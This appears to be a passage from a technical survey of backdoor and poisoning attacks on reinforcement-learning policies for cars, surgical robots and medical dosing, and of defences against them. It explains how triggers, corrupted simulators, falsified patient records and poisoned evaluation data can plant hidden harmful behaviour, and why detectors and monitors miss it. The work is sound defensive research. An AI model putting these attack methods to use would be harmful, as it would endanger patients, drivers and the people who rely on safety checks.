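Jin and colleagues call this test informal, and it included only 27 trials. Surgeons might react sooner than the students did because they know what a normal movement looks like. But the students had been told to look for odd behaviour, whereas a surgeon who has watched the robot work properly hundreds of times may not be looking for it. The students also only had to press a key, not stop the arm. In telesurgery, a round-trip network delay of 0.2 seconds would add another 4 mm of movement at 20 mm/s.

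Half a second is therefore plausible for an automatic limit on position or force, or for a surgeon who already suspects a fault and has a foot on the stop pedal, but it is much too short for someone who first has to realise that the policy has gone wrong.

### When stopping is not enough

A surgical robot can often stop and hold still without causing further harm, whereas a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Surgeons also choose the task, watch a small, well-lit area and can take over, while a driver has to follow traffic in every direction.

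This advantage disappears if the target action does its damage immediately. The retractor robot holds tissue out of the surgeon's working area, so a backdoor that opened its gripper could let the tissue slip back. The controllers on Zhang and colleagues' industrial arms did not block a similar action, dropping an item. A sudden movement could also cause immediate harm when a needle is halfway through a blood vessel wall.

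An attacker would want the trigger to appear at a dangerous step in the operation. *BadRL* did the equivalent in games by poisoning only the states in which the target action did the most harm. In surgery, the trigger could be an object that appears only at the dangerous step, such as a particular clip or needle. But if that object appears in every operation of that type, the first realistic rehearsal will reveal the backdoor.

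### Small datasets and borrowed simulators

The telesurgery policies learned from 80 demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing, whereas the robot policies in the Daze experiments trained on 2 million steps. A small dataset gives each contributor a lot of influence. Five altered demonstrations, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would be 5% of the suturing set. But small datasets are also easier to defend, because an experienced surgeon could watch all 100 recordings in a few working days at most.

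Simulation removes that limit on data but makes the policy depend on the simulated body. A simulated object has one shape for display and a simpler one for calculating contact. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker could corrupt training by changing only the contact shape. The object looked normal on screen, but the robot learned to grip a shape that the real object did not have.

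In their picking task, policies trained on altered objects succeeded about 89% of the time in the corrupted simulation. Success fell by 56 percentage points when the researchers restored the correct shape, and by an average of 62 points in tests with a physical arm and three household objects. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers. Outside contributors had supplied 2,268 of the 3,358 models in one public collection the researchers examined.

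Nobody has reported corrupting a policy by tampering with simulated organs. If someone altered a shared surgical simulator so that instruments made contact with the liver a few millimetres below its visible surface, a policy trained there might learn to reach too deep. The fault would have no trigger, so it would affect every attempt, and a test on an artificial or animal organ should reveal it before the robot is used on a patient.

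Testing a corrupted policy in the simulator where it was trained would not reveal the fault. The *SimRetract* experiments show how simulated tests can miss failures even when the software is uncorrupted. In simulation, variants of the retractor policy grasped the tool 80% to 96% of the time. On the physical robot, the variant without a mask marking the tool in the image grasped it in only 22% of trials and kept hold of it in 12%. A developer who relied on the simulated scores would have had little warning of this drop.

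Patients also vary more than roads do in some respects. Fat, scar tissue and earlier operations change what the camera picks up and how tissue responds. If a robot moves strangely once in an unusual abdomen, the surgical team may blame the anatomy, especially when the clean policy also fails fairly often. The clean telesurgery policies failed in 10% to 50% of trials.

### A dose that is slightly too high

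A wrong movement is at least visible. With drugs, each dose may look reasonable while the total does harm.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a corrupted policy makes their insulin pump deliver 0.2 units an hour too much overnight. After five hours the excess is one unit, which can eventually take the person from 110 to 60 mg/dL, below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood sugar. Stopping the pump then doesn't remove the insulin already delivered. The patient needs sugar and has to be awake to take it. A limit on each dose would miss an excess this small, and another patient might need the extra 0.2 units an hour.

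The existing experiments on RL and insulin test faulty sensor readings. In *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) tested an RL controller called RL4BG with failed glucose readings and with readings that were subtly wrong for a long time, and found it vulnerable to them. The controller's training was clean, so the result is evidence that a bad decision can lead to a bad dose, but not that a backdoor can be planted.

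An attacker can corrupt a hospital dosing policy more directly, by altering the stored patient records it learns from. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a dosing policy for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The policy learned from records of past patients in MIMIC-III, a hospital database, and chose among five levels of intravenous fluid and five of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward came only at the end of each patient's record and was positive if the patient survived. One false outcome therefore changes the estimated value of every dose that patient received.

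A small amount of tampering could be enough. Suppose 100 similar patients received a low dose and 70 survived, while another 100 received a high dose and 60 survived. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the low dose is worth 0.70 and the high dose 0.60. If 11 deaths in the high-dose group are recorded as survivals, the value of the high dose rises to 0.71 and the learner selects it, even though ten more patients in every hundred died on that dose. Treatments that doctors seriously consider often differ by margins this small, whereas waiting at a junction is much safer than driving into crossing traffic.

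A backdoor can also be triggered by which values are missing from a patient's record. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used MIMIC-III data to plant such a backdoor in a model that predicted deaths but did not choose treatments. A dosing policy trained on such records could conceivably learn a similar trigger, and someone could then activate it by leaving out certain tests.

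The sepsis policy recommends doses to a doctor, who can refuse an absurd one. That protection is much weaker when the doctor might have chosen the recommended dose anyway.

### Judging a policy from poisoned records

Developers can't try an untested dosing policy on patients, so they estimate its value from the records of patients whom doctors treated, which is called off-policy evaluation. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked this step by altering the recorded states to make a bad policy look good enough to approve, or a good one look bad.

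Many of these methods give each past patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the treatment given ÷ doctors' probability of giving it)

Suppose a patient received a drug on each of three days. The new policy would give it with probability 0.9 each day, and the doctors gave it with probability 0.3, so the patient's weight is (0.9/0.3)³ = 27. Developers have to estimate the doctors' probability from the same records. If altered states lower that estimate to 0.15, the weight becomes (0.9/0.15)³ = 216, and this patient counts eight times as much.

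Lobo and colleagues tested five evaluation methods on simulated tasks that included treating HIV and cancer. For HIV, a method based on the Bellman equation misjudged the policy's value by 343% to 441%. Two methods that divide by the total of the weights, which limits how much one patient can count, were off by less than 0.3%. However, one of them was off by 100% in a simulated driving task. For cancer, no method was off by more than 11%.

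It is unclear how much data the attacker altered. Lobo and colleagues give 3% to 5% of states in their summary, but the table with the 343% figure lists the share as 1.0, which means all states in their notation. The attacker also knew the policy and had the whole dataset. The attack did not change the policy, but it could help a poisoned policy gain approval if the same records were used for both training and evaluation.

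### Harm that takes months to notice

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoned AI, and sometimes years. They reviewed 41 security studies and built eight hypothetical attacks from them, mostly carried out by staff with ordinary access to data. The attacks and detection times are projections, not findings from experiments or real incidents. None of the attacks involves a robot, and the only one on an RL agent targets a program that schedules operating rooms, where false feedback makes it favour certain providers.

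They also conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the dataset. That figure comes largely from work on language models and medical images, and it can't be applied directly to the telesurgery policies, whose training sets contained at most 100 demonstrations each.

A simple calculation suggests that a hospital would be slow to detect the harm in the sepsis example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 70% to 60%, it would have to compare about 350 patients treated under each policy. At 30 patients a month, that would take nearly a year, and by then about 35 more patients would have died than under the better policy.

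Each of those deaths would look like an ordinary death from a dangerous disease. Investigators of a car crash can replay the traffic with a clean policy and see whether the car brakes, but nobody can treat the same patient again with the other dose. Investigators could reach 350 patients sooner by combining records from several hospitals, although Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy law can make such comparisons harder.

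## Why ordinary testing misses backdoors, and how they are detected and removed

A hospital would need results from hundreds of patients to notice the harm from the corrupted sepsis policy. Developers of cars and surgical robots can run thousands of simulated episodes before anyone is at risk, and a fault that affects every episode soon shows up. A backdoor stays hidden in these tests because the attacker has trained the policy to behave normally until the trigger appears.

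### What 10,000 successful episodes prove

If a policy fails in a share p of episodes, it passes n independent episodes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible after a perfect record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

A developer whose policy passes all 10,000 episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. This holds only if the episodes are independent. Replaying 50 traffic scenes with small variations gives much less information than running 10,000 different scenes.

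The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the trigger never appears during testing, a policy that crashes whenever it detects the trigger will pass as easily as a clean one, however many episodes are run. A trigger that appears by chance in one episode in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test episodes, but on the road the attacker decides how often it appears.

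Average scores don't help much in detecting backdoors either. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a clean agent and a backdoored one to cross a small grid without stepping in lava. Without the trigger, both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes. Over that many episodes, the success rates of two equally good agents can differ by about two percentage points by chance, so a developer would miss a small loss of performance even with a clean agent for comparison.

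Guessing the trigger is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A patch of 3 by 3 black or white pixels can take 512 forms and fit in 6,724 places in an 84-by-84-pixel image, giving 3.4 million combinations. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 5 × 10²¹ patterns before counting positions. A tester might not need the exact pattern, because networks often respond to similar ones, but wouldn't know whether to look for a patch, a spoken word or a movement by another car.

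### Removing the unfamiliar part of an observation

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a filter that removes the trigger from observations before the policy receives them. The defender only has to know what ordinary observations look like, not what the trigger looks like.

Suppose a car's observation consists of its speed, the gap ahead and a spare reading that is always 0 in clean driving. The trigger changes (15, 30, 0) to (15, 30, 1). Because the third reading never varies in clean driving, the filter discards the change and passes (15, 30, 0) to the policy.

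Most observations have no spare reading, so the filter has to find the unused part mathematically. The defender first runs the suspect policy in a trusted environment and collects observations. From these, the defender calculates the directions along which clean observations vary, u₁, u₂ and so on, in order of how much they vary. Each direction is a fixed combination of readings, at right angles to all the others. The filter keeps the first d directions and rebuilds every new observation s from those alone:

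filtered s = (u₁·s)u₁ + (u₂·s)u₂ + … + (u_d·s)u_d

This filtering is a projection. Projecting an observation that contains a trigger gives the same result as projecting the clean observation and the trigger separately and adding the results. If the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, its projection is zero, and the policy receives only the filtered clean observation.

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much value the filtered policy loses compared with the best policy, whether or not the trigger is present:

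loss ≤ L × √(variance in the discarded directions) ÷ (1 − γ)² + ε

L measures how strongly the policy can react to a small change in its observation, and ε is the error from having limited clean data. Halving ε takes four times as much data. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has a larger effect, multiplying the first term by 100 and the amount of clean data needed by 10,000. For a car that has to plan well ahead, the formula is therefore more useful for explaining the method than for calculating a safety margin.

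The proof also assumes that the backdoored policy is as good as the best policy when the trigger is absent.

The researchers tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the observation was 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed a byte that is always zero in clean play. In Breakout, the trigger was a small square in the corner of the image. With enough clean data, the filtered policies scored about as well with the trigger as they normally did without it. This took no more than 24 observations in Boxing and no more than about 37,000 in Breakout.

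Choosing d is difficult. If it is too small, the filter discards information that the policy needs, and if it is too large, the trigger may get through. In Breakout, the best value was about 20,000 of the 28,224 possible directions. Vyas and colleagues found that preparing the filter for Breakout took several days, longer than training the agent. The computation for each observation grows with the square of the observation's size, so an image made up of a million numbers would need about 1,250 times as much computation as a Breakout observation.

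In a car, the filter poses a further problem that could not have shown up in either game. It can remove anything absent from the clean data, whether or not an attacker put it there. If no clean drive included a horse and rider, the filter might remove part of their image, leaving the policy with less information about something the car must not hit.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same projection to software that manages mobile networks and also uses it as an alarm. It measures the distance between each observation and its filtered version and raises an alert if the distance exceeds a threshold, so the operator at least knows that the filter has removed something. In the three-number example, the distance is 0 for the clean observation and 1 for the triggered one.

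### Replacing a suspicious observation with a prediction

A sudden trigger also breaks the continuity between one observation and the next. A car moving at 10 m/s towards a parked vehicle 30 metres away should be 29 metres from it a tenth of a second later. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. If the actual observation is too far from the prediction, the defence gives the policy the prediction instead.

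They tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They collected 50,000 clean steps to train the predictor, then showed the trigger on either one step or two consecutive steps in every twenty. They also trained a second predictor to produce observations that were accurate and led the policy to the right action. The table gives the robot's scores at two stages of its training.

| Training steps | Trigger | No attack | No defence | Simple predictor | Predictor that also matches actions |
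| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | one step | 1,523 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1,516 |
| 800,000 | one step | 2,994 | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| 500,000 | two steps | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| 800,000 | two steps | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

The second predictor was worse than the simple one at predicting the state. For the less trained robot, its average error was 0.31, compared with 0.17. But the policy chose much more accurate actions when it used the second predictor, with an average error of 0.08 instead of 0.35. Accurate actions matter more when the trigger lasts two steps, because a wrong action at the first step makes the next prediction worse.

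Chen and colleagues report an average loss of only 1.41% across four results, but two of those were above the unattacked score and the worst was a 12% loss. They did not test triggers that last longer than two steps. If a car's policy makes ten decisions a second, a sign that the car passes in one second would stay in view for ten decisions, and by the end the predictor would be relying on many of its own earlier predictions.

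Nothing new enters the scene in Hopper, but on a street a pedestrian can step out from behind a van. The predictor cannot predict the pedestrian from the previous observation, so the defence could wrongly classify the real image as an attack and give the policy a prediction of an empty street. A developer could avoid this particular danger by using a mismatch between the predicted and actual images only to raise an alarm.

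### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining the policy

Filtering leaves the backdoor in the policy. Extra training on clean data often leaves it there too, as it did with the industrial arms and the BAFFLE agents, because that data never contains the trigger. To make retraining more effective, the developer has to find something close to the trigger.

*PolicyCleanse* (2022) searches for backdoor triggers in competitive games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. As Vyas and colleagues describe the method, the defender reverses the reward and trains an opponent to make the suspect agent do badly. If a sequence of moves makes the agent's performance collapse, the defender treats it as a likely trigger and retrains the agent on both normal episodes and episodes that contain the sequence.

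The junction car shows why retraining mixes episodes that contain the trigger with normal ones. Suppose a search finds that two taps on another driver's brakes make the car pull out. During retraining, the developer shows the car this signal at step 1 but uses the genuine rewards. Pulling out is worth −1 on average and waiting is worth 6.2, so the car learns to wait when it detects the signal. The normal episodes are included to stop it forgetting how to drive.

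The reconstructed sequence may only resemble the real trigger, so the car could learn to ignore the reconstruction but still respond to the real trigger. Repeating the search after retraining can reveal some of these failures. A search that finds no trigger is weaker evidence than one that does, because it may have looked for the wrong kind.

The search can also find weaknesses that nobody planted, because *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) defines a trigger as a sequence of moves that makes the agent perform badly. A developer who wants a safe car has good reason to repair the weakness whether or not it was planted, but finding it doesn't by itself prove that a supplier was dishonest.

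Plan2Cleanse simulates possible sequences of moves, rather than training an opponent, and tries to find a harmful sequence in as few trial runs as possible. After finding a trigger, it adjusts the agent's behaviour at run time, without retraining, to avoid the trigger and keep the expected return as high as possible. This could suit someone for whom retraining is impractical, but the backdoor stays in the weights, so removing the protection would expose it again.

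BIRD is another method for detecting and removing backdoors. Guo and Huang (2026) note in *PolicyGuard* that it needs the agent's value network, which many algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate returns. An agent can act without this network, so someone who downloaded only the policy may not have it, though the developer who trained the agent does.

### Looking for unusual activity inside the network

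When a neural network receives an observation, each of its neurons produces a number called an activation. In their lava task, Vyas and colleagues compared the activations when the agent could see the trigger with those when it could see the goal. Some neurons had quite different activations in the two cases.

The detector learns only from episodes without the trigger. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 of these episodes and finds the range that contains the middle 96% of each neuron's values. In a new episode, it counts the activations that fall outside these ranges and classifies the episode as abnormal if the count exceeds a set limit.

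The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 limits each, and they needed episodes that contained the trigger to compare them. A defender who has never seen the trigger can choose a limit that keeps false alarms at 3%, but can't tell whether it also catches 92% of attacks. The published rates are for whole episodes, so they don't show whether the alarm would come before the agent stepped into the lava.

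Defenders can also train a detector on the internals of many clean and backdoored policies. TrojAI, a challenge run by two US government agencies, used 300 RL models to train and test such detectors. Vyas and colleagues consider this approach impractical for self-driving cars because few organisations could afford to train so many driving policies.

### Checking each action

PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented at ICML 2026, uses observations and actions instead of activations, so it works on a policy whose weights the defender can't inspect. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is low for situations similar to the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones.

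In a simple version with one recorded example and an initial uncertainty of 1, the formula is

remaining uncertainty = 1 − k²

where k is the similarity between the new situation and the recorded one, from 0 to 1. If k is 0.95, the uncertainty is about 0.10. If k is 0.2, it is 0.96. A car that waits at a busy junction resembles many recorded examples and gets a low score, while one that suddenly accelerates into traffic gets a high score.

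The defender collects 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment and trains the model on them. The model is designed for complete episodes, so while an episode is still running, PolicyGuard adds endings from recorded episodes to what the agent has done so far and combines the resulting uncertainty scores.

Guo and Huang compared PolicyGuard with five other methods on three Atari games with patch triggers and four simulated two-player contests where the opponent's moves were the trigger. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored step as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

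| Method | What it needs at run time | Patch triggers | Opponent's moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | probability of every action | 0.900 | – |
| PolicyGuard | observations and actions so far | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| SCALE-UP | observations and actions | 0.841 | – |
| SHINE | the complete episode | 0.819 | 0.796 |
| PolicyCleanse | observations and actions | – | 0.718 |
| Neural Cleanse | probability of every action | 0.714 | – |

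STRIP, SCALE-UP and Neural Cleanse were developed for image classifiers. STRIP was better than PolicyGuard at detecting patch triggers, but it needs the probability of every action, which a supplier may not reveal. SHINE gives its result after the episode has ended, so it can help an investigator but is too late to protect a passenger during that episode.

PolicyGuard also detected Q-Incept, the attack whose false rewards pass a range check. In two Atari games, it caught 75% and 80% of the backdoored steps and raised false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. It performed considerably worse when Guo and Huang added strong random noise to the observations. That could be a problem for self-driving cars, because rain, darkness and dirt add noise to camera images.

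### Unusually sharp loss landscapes

The methods described so far examine a finished policy, but a May 2026 finding suggests that a developer might notice a backdoor while it is forming. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how training changes when an attacker plants a backdoor.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. If the loss is the height of a landscape and the weights are a position in it, training moves downhill. The landscape is sharp where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. For a single weight w, a loss of 100w² is sharper than a loss of w², because moving 0.1 from the lowest point raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.01.

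Ma and colleagues found that the range of sharpness was 635% wider under backdoor attacks than in ordinary training. The corresponding increase was 99% for the size of the weights and 19% for a measure of how many independent features the network uses. They attribute the sharpness to how attackers teach the trigger, which requires a few records, often with large false rewards, to create a strong response to a signal that otherwise never occurs.

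The study covered four attacks on nine simulated tasks, three of them involving robots. A wider range shows only that the extremes moved further apart. Many backdoored runs could still have had the same sharpness as clean ones, so the 635% figure is little help in estimating how often a detector would be right.

Ma and colleagues propose using sharpness to detect backdoors, but they leave this for future work and give no detection rate. They suggest watching for abnormal rises or falls in sharpness during training. Sharpness varies so much between tasks that no single threshold would suit them all, and researchers don't yet know what else could cause abnormal values. For instance, a developer who changes the reward function halfway through training might cause a jump without any attack.

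Sharpness-aware minimisation, the training method that improved scores on corrupted data in earlier experiments, can also make backdoor attacks more successful. In the same study, it raised the attack success rate from 18% to 33% when the attacker added a backdoor to an already trained robot policy. The method also flattens the landscape, so low sharpness in a policy trained this way is not reassuring evidence that it has no backdoor.

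Some other common training techniques weakened backdoors. Weight clipping, which limits how large any weight can become, lowered the success of attacks on trained policies by an average of 17%, but it also lowered normal performance by 20%. These techniques were active while the attacker planted the backdoor, so the results don't show whether they can remove an existing one.

### What the defender must already have

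None of these methods requires knowing the exact trigger, but some work against only one kind. Guo and Huang classify the projection filter as a defence against triggers added to the observation, and PolicyCleanse as a defence against triggers made of an opponent's moves. A developer who doesn't know which kind an attacker will use would have to use more than one method.

| Method | Reference the defender needs | Access to the policy | Kind of trigger |
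| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection filter | clean observations from a trusted environment | its inputs | added to the observation, in directions that clean data don't use |
| Predicted observations | 50,000 clean steps in the Hopper test | its actions, and in practice its weights to train the better predictor | one that makes the observation differ from the prediction |
| PolicyCleanse | an environment where the defender controls the opponent | its actions to search, its weights to retrain | opponent's moves |
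| Plan2Cleanse | an environment for trial runs | its actions | opponent's moves |
| Activation ranges | 10,000 clean episodes in the lava test | its internal activations | no particular kind |
| PolicyGuard | 20,000 clean episodes | observations and actions | patches and opponent's moves in published tests |
| Sharpness | ordinary training runs for comparison | its weights during training | no particular kind |

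In published tests, some of these methods have been defeated by adaptive triggers, which an attacker designs with a defence in mind. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard in two of the contests against attackers who knew how it worked. Those attackers could not make the backdoor both effective and hidden without spoiling the agent's normal play, but other attackers may find approaches that the researchers did not try.

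### When the simulator is the suspect

Almost every method in the table compares the policy's inputs or behaviour with a clean reference. If that reference comes from a simulator that contains Daze, the reference may include the trigger.

If the corrupted simulator sets the car's spare reading to 1 in 1% of steps, that reading has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰ in their experiments. By that rule, the filter would keep the spare reading and let the trigger through. PolicyGuard would have a similar problem. Its 20,000 episodes can contain up to 4 million steps, of which 40,000 would show the agent obeying the trigger, and its model would learn to treat this as normal behaviour.

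A simulator might also stop showing the trigger once training ends. The reference data would then be clean and the defences could work, but the developer couldn't tell that the data was clean. Monitoring sharpness requires an uncorrupted training run for comparison, which a developer who has trained only in the corrupted simulator doesn't have.

Bharti and colleagues suggest driving a car with an untrusted policy in an enclosed facility for a few days. At ten steps a second, 50,000 steps take 83 minutes and 4 million take 111 hours, so a car company could collect either amount. The enclosed roads would have to be free of triggers, and they would still lack much of what happens in a city. The detector could therefore flag snow or a crowd leaving a stadium as an attack. A second simulator written by different people could supply more variety, although the detector might react to harmless differences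 between the simulators.

Collecting clean data is harder in surgery because the developer can't let a suspect policy operate on patients to find out what normal behaviour looks like. Artificial tissue is safer, but a detector trained on it might flag every living patient as abnormal.

### What false alarms would cost

PolicyGuard had a false alarm rate of 10% per step against Q-Incept. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, that rate would produce about one false alarm every second. If an attacker shows the trigger on one step in a million and the detector catches 80% of those steps, only about one alarm in 125,000 would be real. A driver would soon ignore the alarms or switch them off.

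A developer could make the system wait for three alarms in a row. If the steps were independent, false alarms would fall to about 36 an hour, and three triggered steps in a row would all raise the alarm about half the time. But unusual scenes last longer than one step, so false alarms would probably cluster, making three in a row more frequent than this. Waiting also lets two wrong commands through in the 0.2 seconds before the third alarm. In the earlier braking example, with an obstacle 33.3 metres ahead, a car that accelerated for that time before braking would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h.

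The consequences of each alarm depend on how the car responds. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, which takes time and requires someone in the driver's seat. Braking hard on a motorway at every alarm could cause the rear-end collisions that the detector is meant to prevent. Slowing down gently is safer if the alarm is false, but may not prevent a crash in time if it is real.

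In an operating theatre, even a false alarm rate of 3% per episode could be too high. If each automated stitch counts as an episode, an operation with 50 stitches has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm between stitches may delay the operation by only a few seconds, but if the needle is halfway through a blood vessel, the surgeon has to take over at once and finish the stitch by hand. After many false alarms, the surgeon may be slower to believe a real one.

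An insulin pump could tolerate more false alarms if each one only switched it temporarily to an established controller. The patient would lose any advantage the learned policy offers during that time, but would still receive insulin.

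## Limits that act outside the learned policy

An insulin pump can switch to an established controller or cap the dose, and a car can follow a rule that keeps it far enough behind the vehicle in front. These limits work whatever has gone wrong with the learned policy. Unlike most detectors, they do not require anyone to know the trigger or collect clean behaviour for comparison, because they check what the policy is about to do. Developers can also train the policy to act safely, but anyone who corrupts the training can corrupt that behaviour too.

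### Safety learned as a limit on cost

Safe RL gives the agent two scores. Reward measures how well it does the task, and cost measures how often it breaks a safety rule. The developer sets a cost limit, κ, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ κ

Many algorithms aim to keep cost below a set limit by using an adjustable penalty weight, λ. They maximise return − λ × cost, raising λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

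Suppose a collision at the junction earns no reward but has a cost of 1. Going at once has a return of 9 and an expected cost of 0.1, while waiting for the gap has a return of 4.58 and no cost. With κ at 0.01, the algorithm raises λ to about 44.2, where 9 − 0.1λ equals 4.58, and the car learns to wait at least nine times in ten. Because the algorithm finds the size of the penalty, the developer can't make the mistake of setting it at −40.

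The limit applies to the average, however, so the car may still go immediately one time in ten. Ruling that out requires a limit of zero, but λ can then grow excessively and make training unstable, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026). This matters in surgery, where the acceptable violation rate may be very low.

### Two backdoors in safe RL

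Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, planted a backdoor in policies trained with a cost limit. Their attacker is either a company hired to do the training or someone who publishes a trained policy for download. The attacker trains one policy that stays within the limit and another that ignores cost. The victim receives a third policy, trained to copy the first in ordinary episodes and the second when the trigger is present.

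In the experiments, three simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering any of eight hazards. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases, which an attacker could set up without touching the robot's sensors. The table shows averages over 100 episodes for one of the safe RL algorithms, TRPO-Lag, with a cost limit of 25. The last column shows results for a clean policy with the same arrangement of vases.

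| Robot | Cost, no trigger | Cost, trigger | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger | Clean policy's cost, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 20.8 | 35.8 | 16.6 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Point (a simple robot) | 22.9 | 55.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 31.4 |
| Ant (four legs) | 22.7 | 41.7 | 32.7 | 54.0 | 24.6 |

The trigger raised the return as well as the cost, probably because the robots stopped making detours around hazards. Someone who monitored only the return would think the robot had improved. Without the trigger, the backdoored Point policy stayed within the cost limit, whereas the clean one exceeded it with a cost of 28.2, so a developer might have preferred the backdoored policy. Costs varied widely between episodes, though, so small differences mean little.

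Guo and colleagues tested the backdoor on 45 combinations of robot, algorithm and trigger frequency. It met their criteria for both effectiveness and stealth in 40 of them. Four of the five failures occurred when the trigger appeared least often during training.

*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, EMSOFT 2024) describes an attack on a form of safe RL that derives the reward from a rule written in temporal logic, the language Chen and colleagues used to define their traffic triggers. The rule might require the robot to eventually reach the goal and always avoid hazards. When the trigger is present, the attacker instead rewards the robot for staying away from the goal and entering a hazard.

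Jiang and colleagues measured violation rates instead of costs. The table shows the share of simulated episodes in which the robot broke the safety rule after the attacker altered 2% of training steps. The trigger was a false reading from an acceleration sensor.

| Task | Violations, no trigger | Violations, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal (reach a target) | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| Circle (drive fast in a circle between walls) | 10.6% | 49.6% |
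| Push (push a box to a target) | 26.8% | 97.8% |
| Button (touch the right button) | 30.0% | 90.2% |

The paper gives no violation rate for a clean policy, so the attack's effect on normal behaviour is uncertain. A car that broke a safety rule in one episode out of ten would fail any serious test, so this is weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than *PNAct* provides. In another version of the attack, the trigger was being close to a hazard, and the robot broke the rule in up to 99.4% of episodes. A developer would probably notice this in the first ordinary tests.

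Both studies show that a constraint learned from corrupted training is corrupted too. A stricter cost limit wouldn't help, because the attacker decides when the policy respects it. Checking the average cost doesn't help much either, because a trigger that appears in one episode in a thousand raises the Point robot's average cost only from 22.90 to 22.93.

### Shields

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions proposed by the policy. To build one, a developer can write a model of how each situation might develop, mark the unsafe states and calculate the risk of reaching them after each action. The shield then blocks any action whose risk is above a set limit.

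With a 1% limit on collision risk, the shield at the junction would block "go" until the gap opens, because going earlier carries a 10% risk. A backdoored car that proposes "go" when it detects a trigger would still stay at the line. The trigger isn't part of the shield's model, so it doesn't affect the risk calculation.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of possible situations. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps cars at least 20 metres apart on a simulated motorway. The shield had 358 entries and took 0.1 seconds to compute for two lanes and a fixed speed, but had 232,216 entries and took 50 seconds for three lanes and variable speed. A city street has far more possible situations than either version of this motorway.

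Checking only the next step takes less computation but can miss danger further ahead. A car accelerating towards a green light is safe now but may be unable to stop if the light changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the safety of a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction. If each of ten steps is 99% safe, the whole manoeuvre is only about 90% safe (0.99¹⁰).

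### A simple controller in reserve

In a Simplex arrangement, a complex controller normally operates the system, and a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because safety depends only on the monitor and the simple controller.

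In the earlier example of a car at 20 m/s, accelerating for 0.1 seconds before braking raised the stopping distance from 33.3 to 36.4 metres. A monitor that checks ten times a second therefore has to take control from the policy while the obstacle is at least 36.4 metres away. It should keep control afterwards, because the trigger may still be in view when the immediate danger has passed.

### Barrier functions

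A control barrier function gives a condition that keeps a system inside a safe set. The developer chooses a function b that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and requires

rate of change of b ≥ −k × b

where k is a positive constant. For a surgical instrument, b could be the distance to a blood vessel. If k is 2 per second, the tip may approach at up to 20 mm/s when it is 10 mm away, 10 mm/s at 5 mm and 2 mm/s at 1 mm. The permitted speed falls to zero at the vessel wall, so the tip never crosses it, provided the arm moves as expected.

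A filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies the condition. If the policy proposes moving towards the vessel at 20 mm/s from 5 mm away, the filter reduces that speed to 10 mm/s but does not change any sideways movement.

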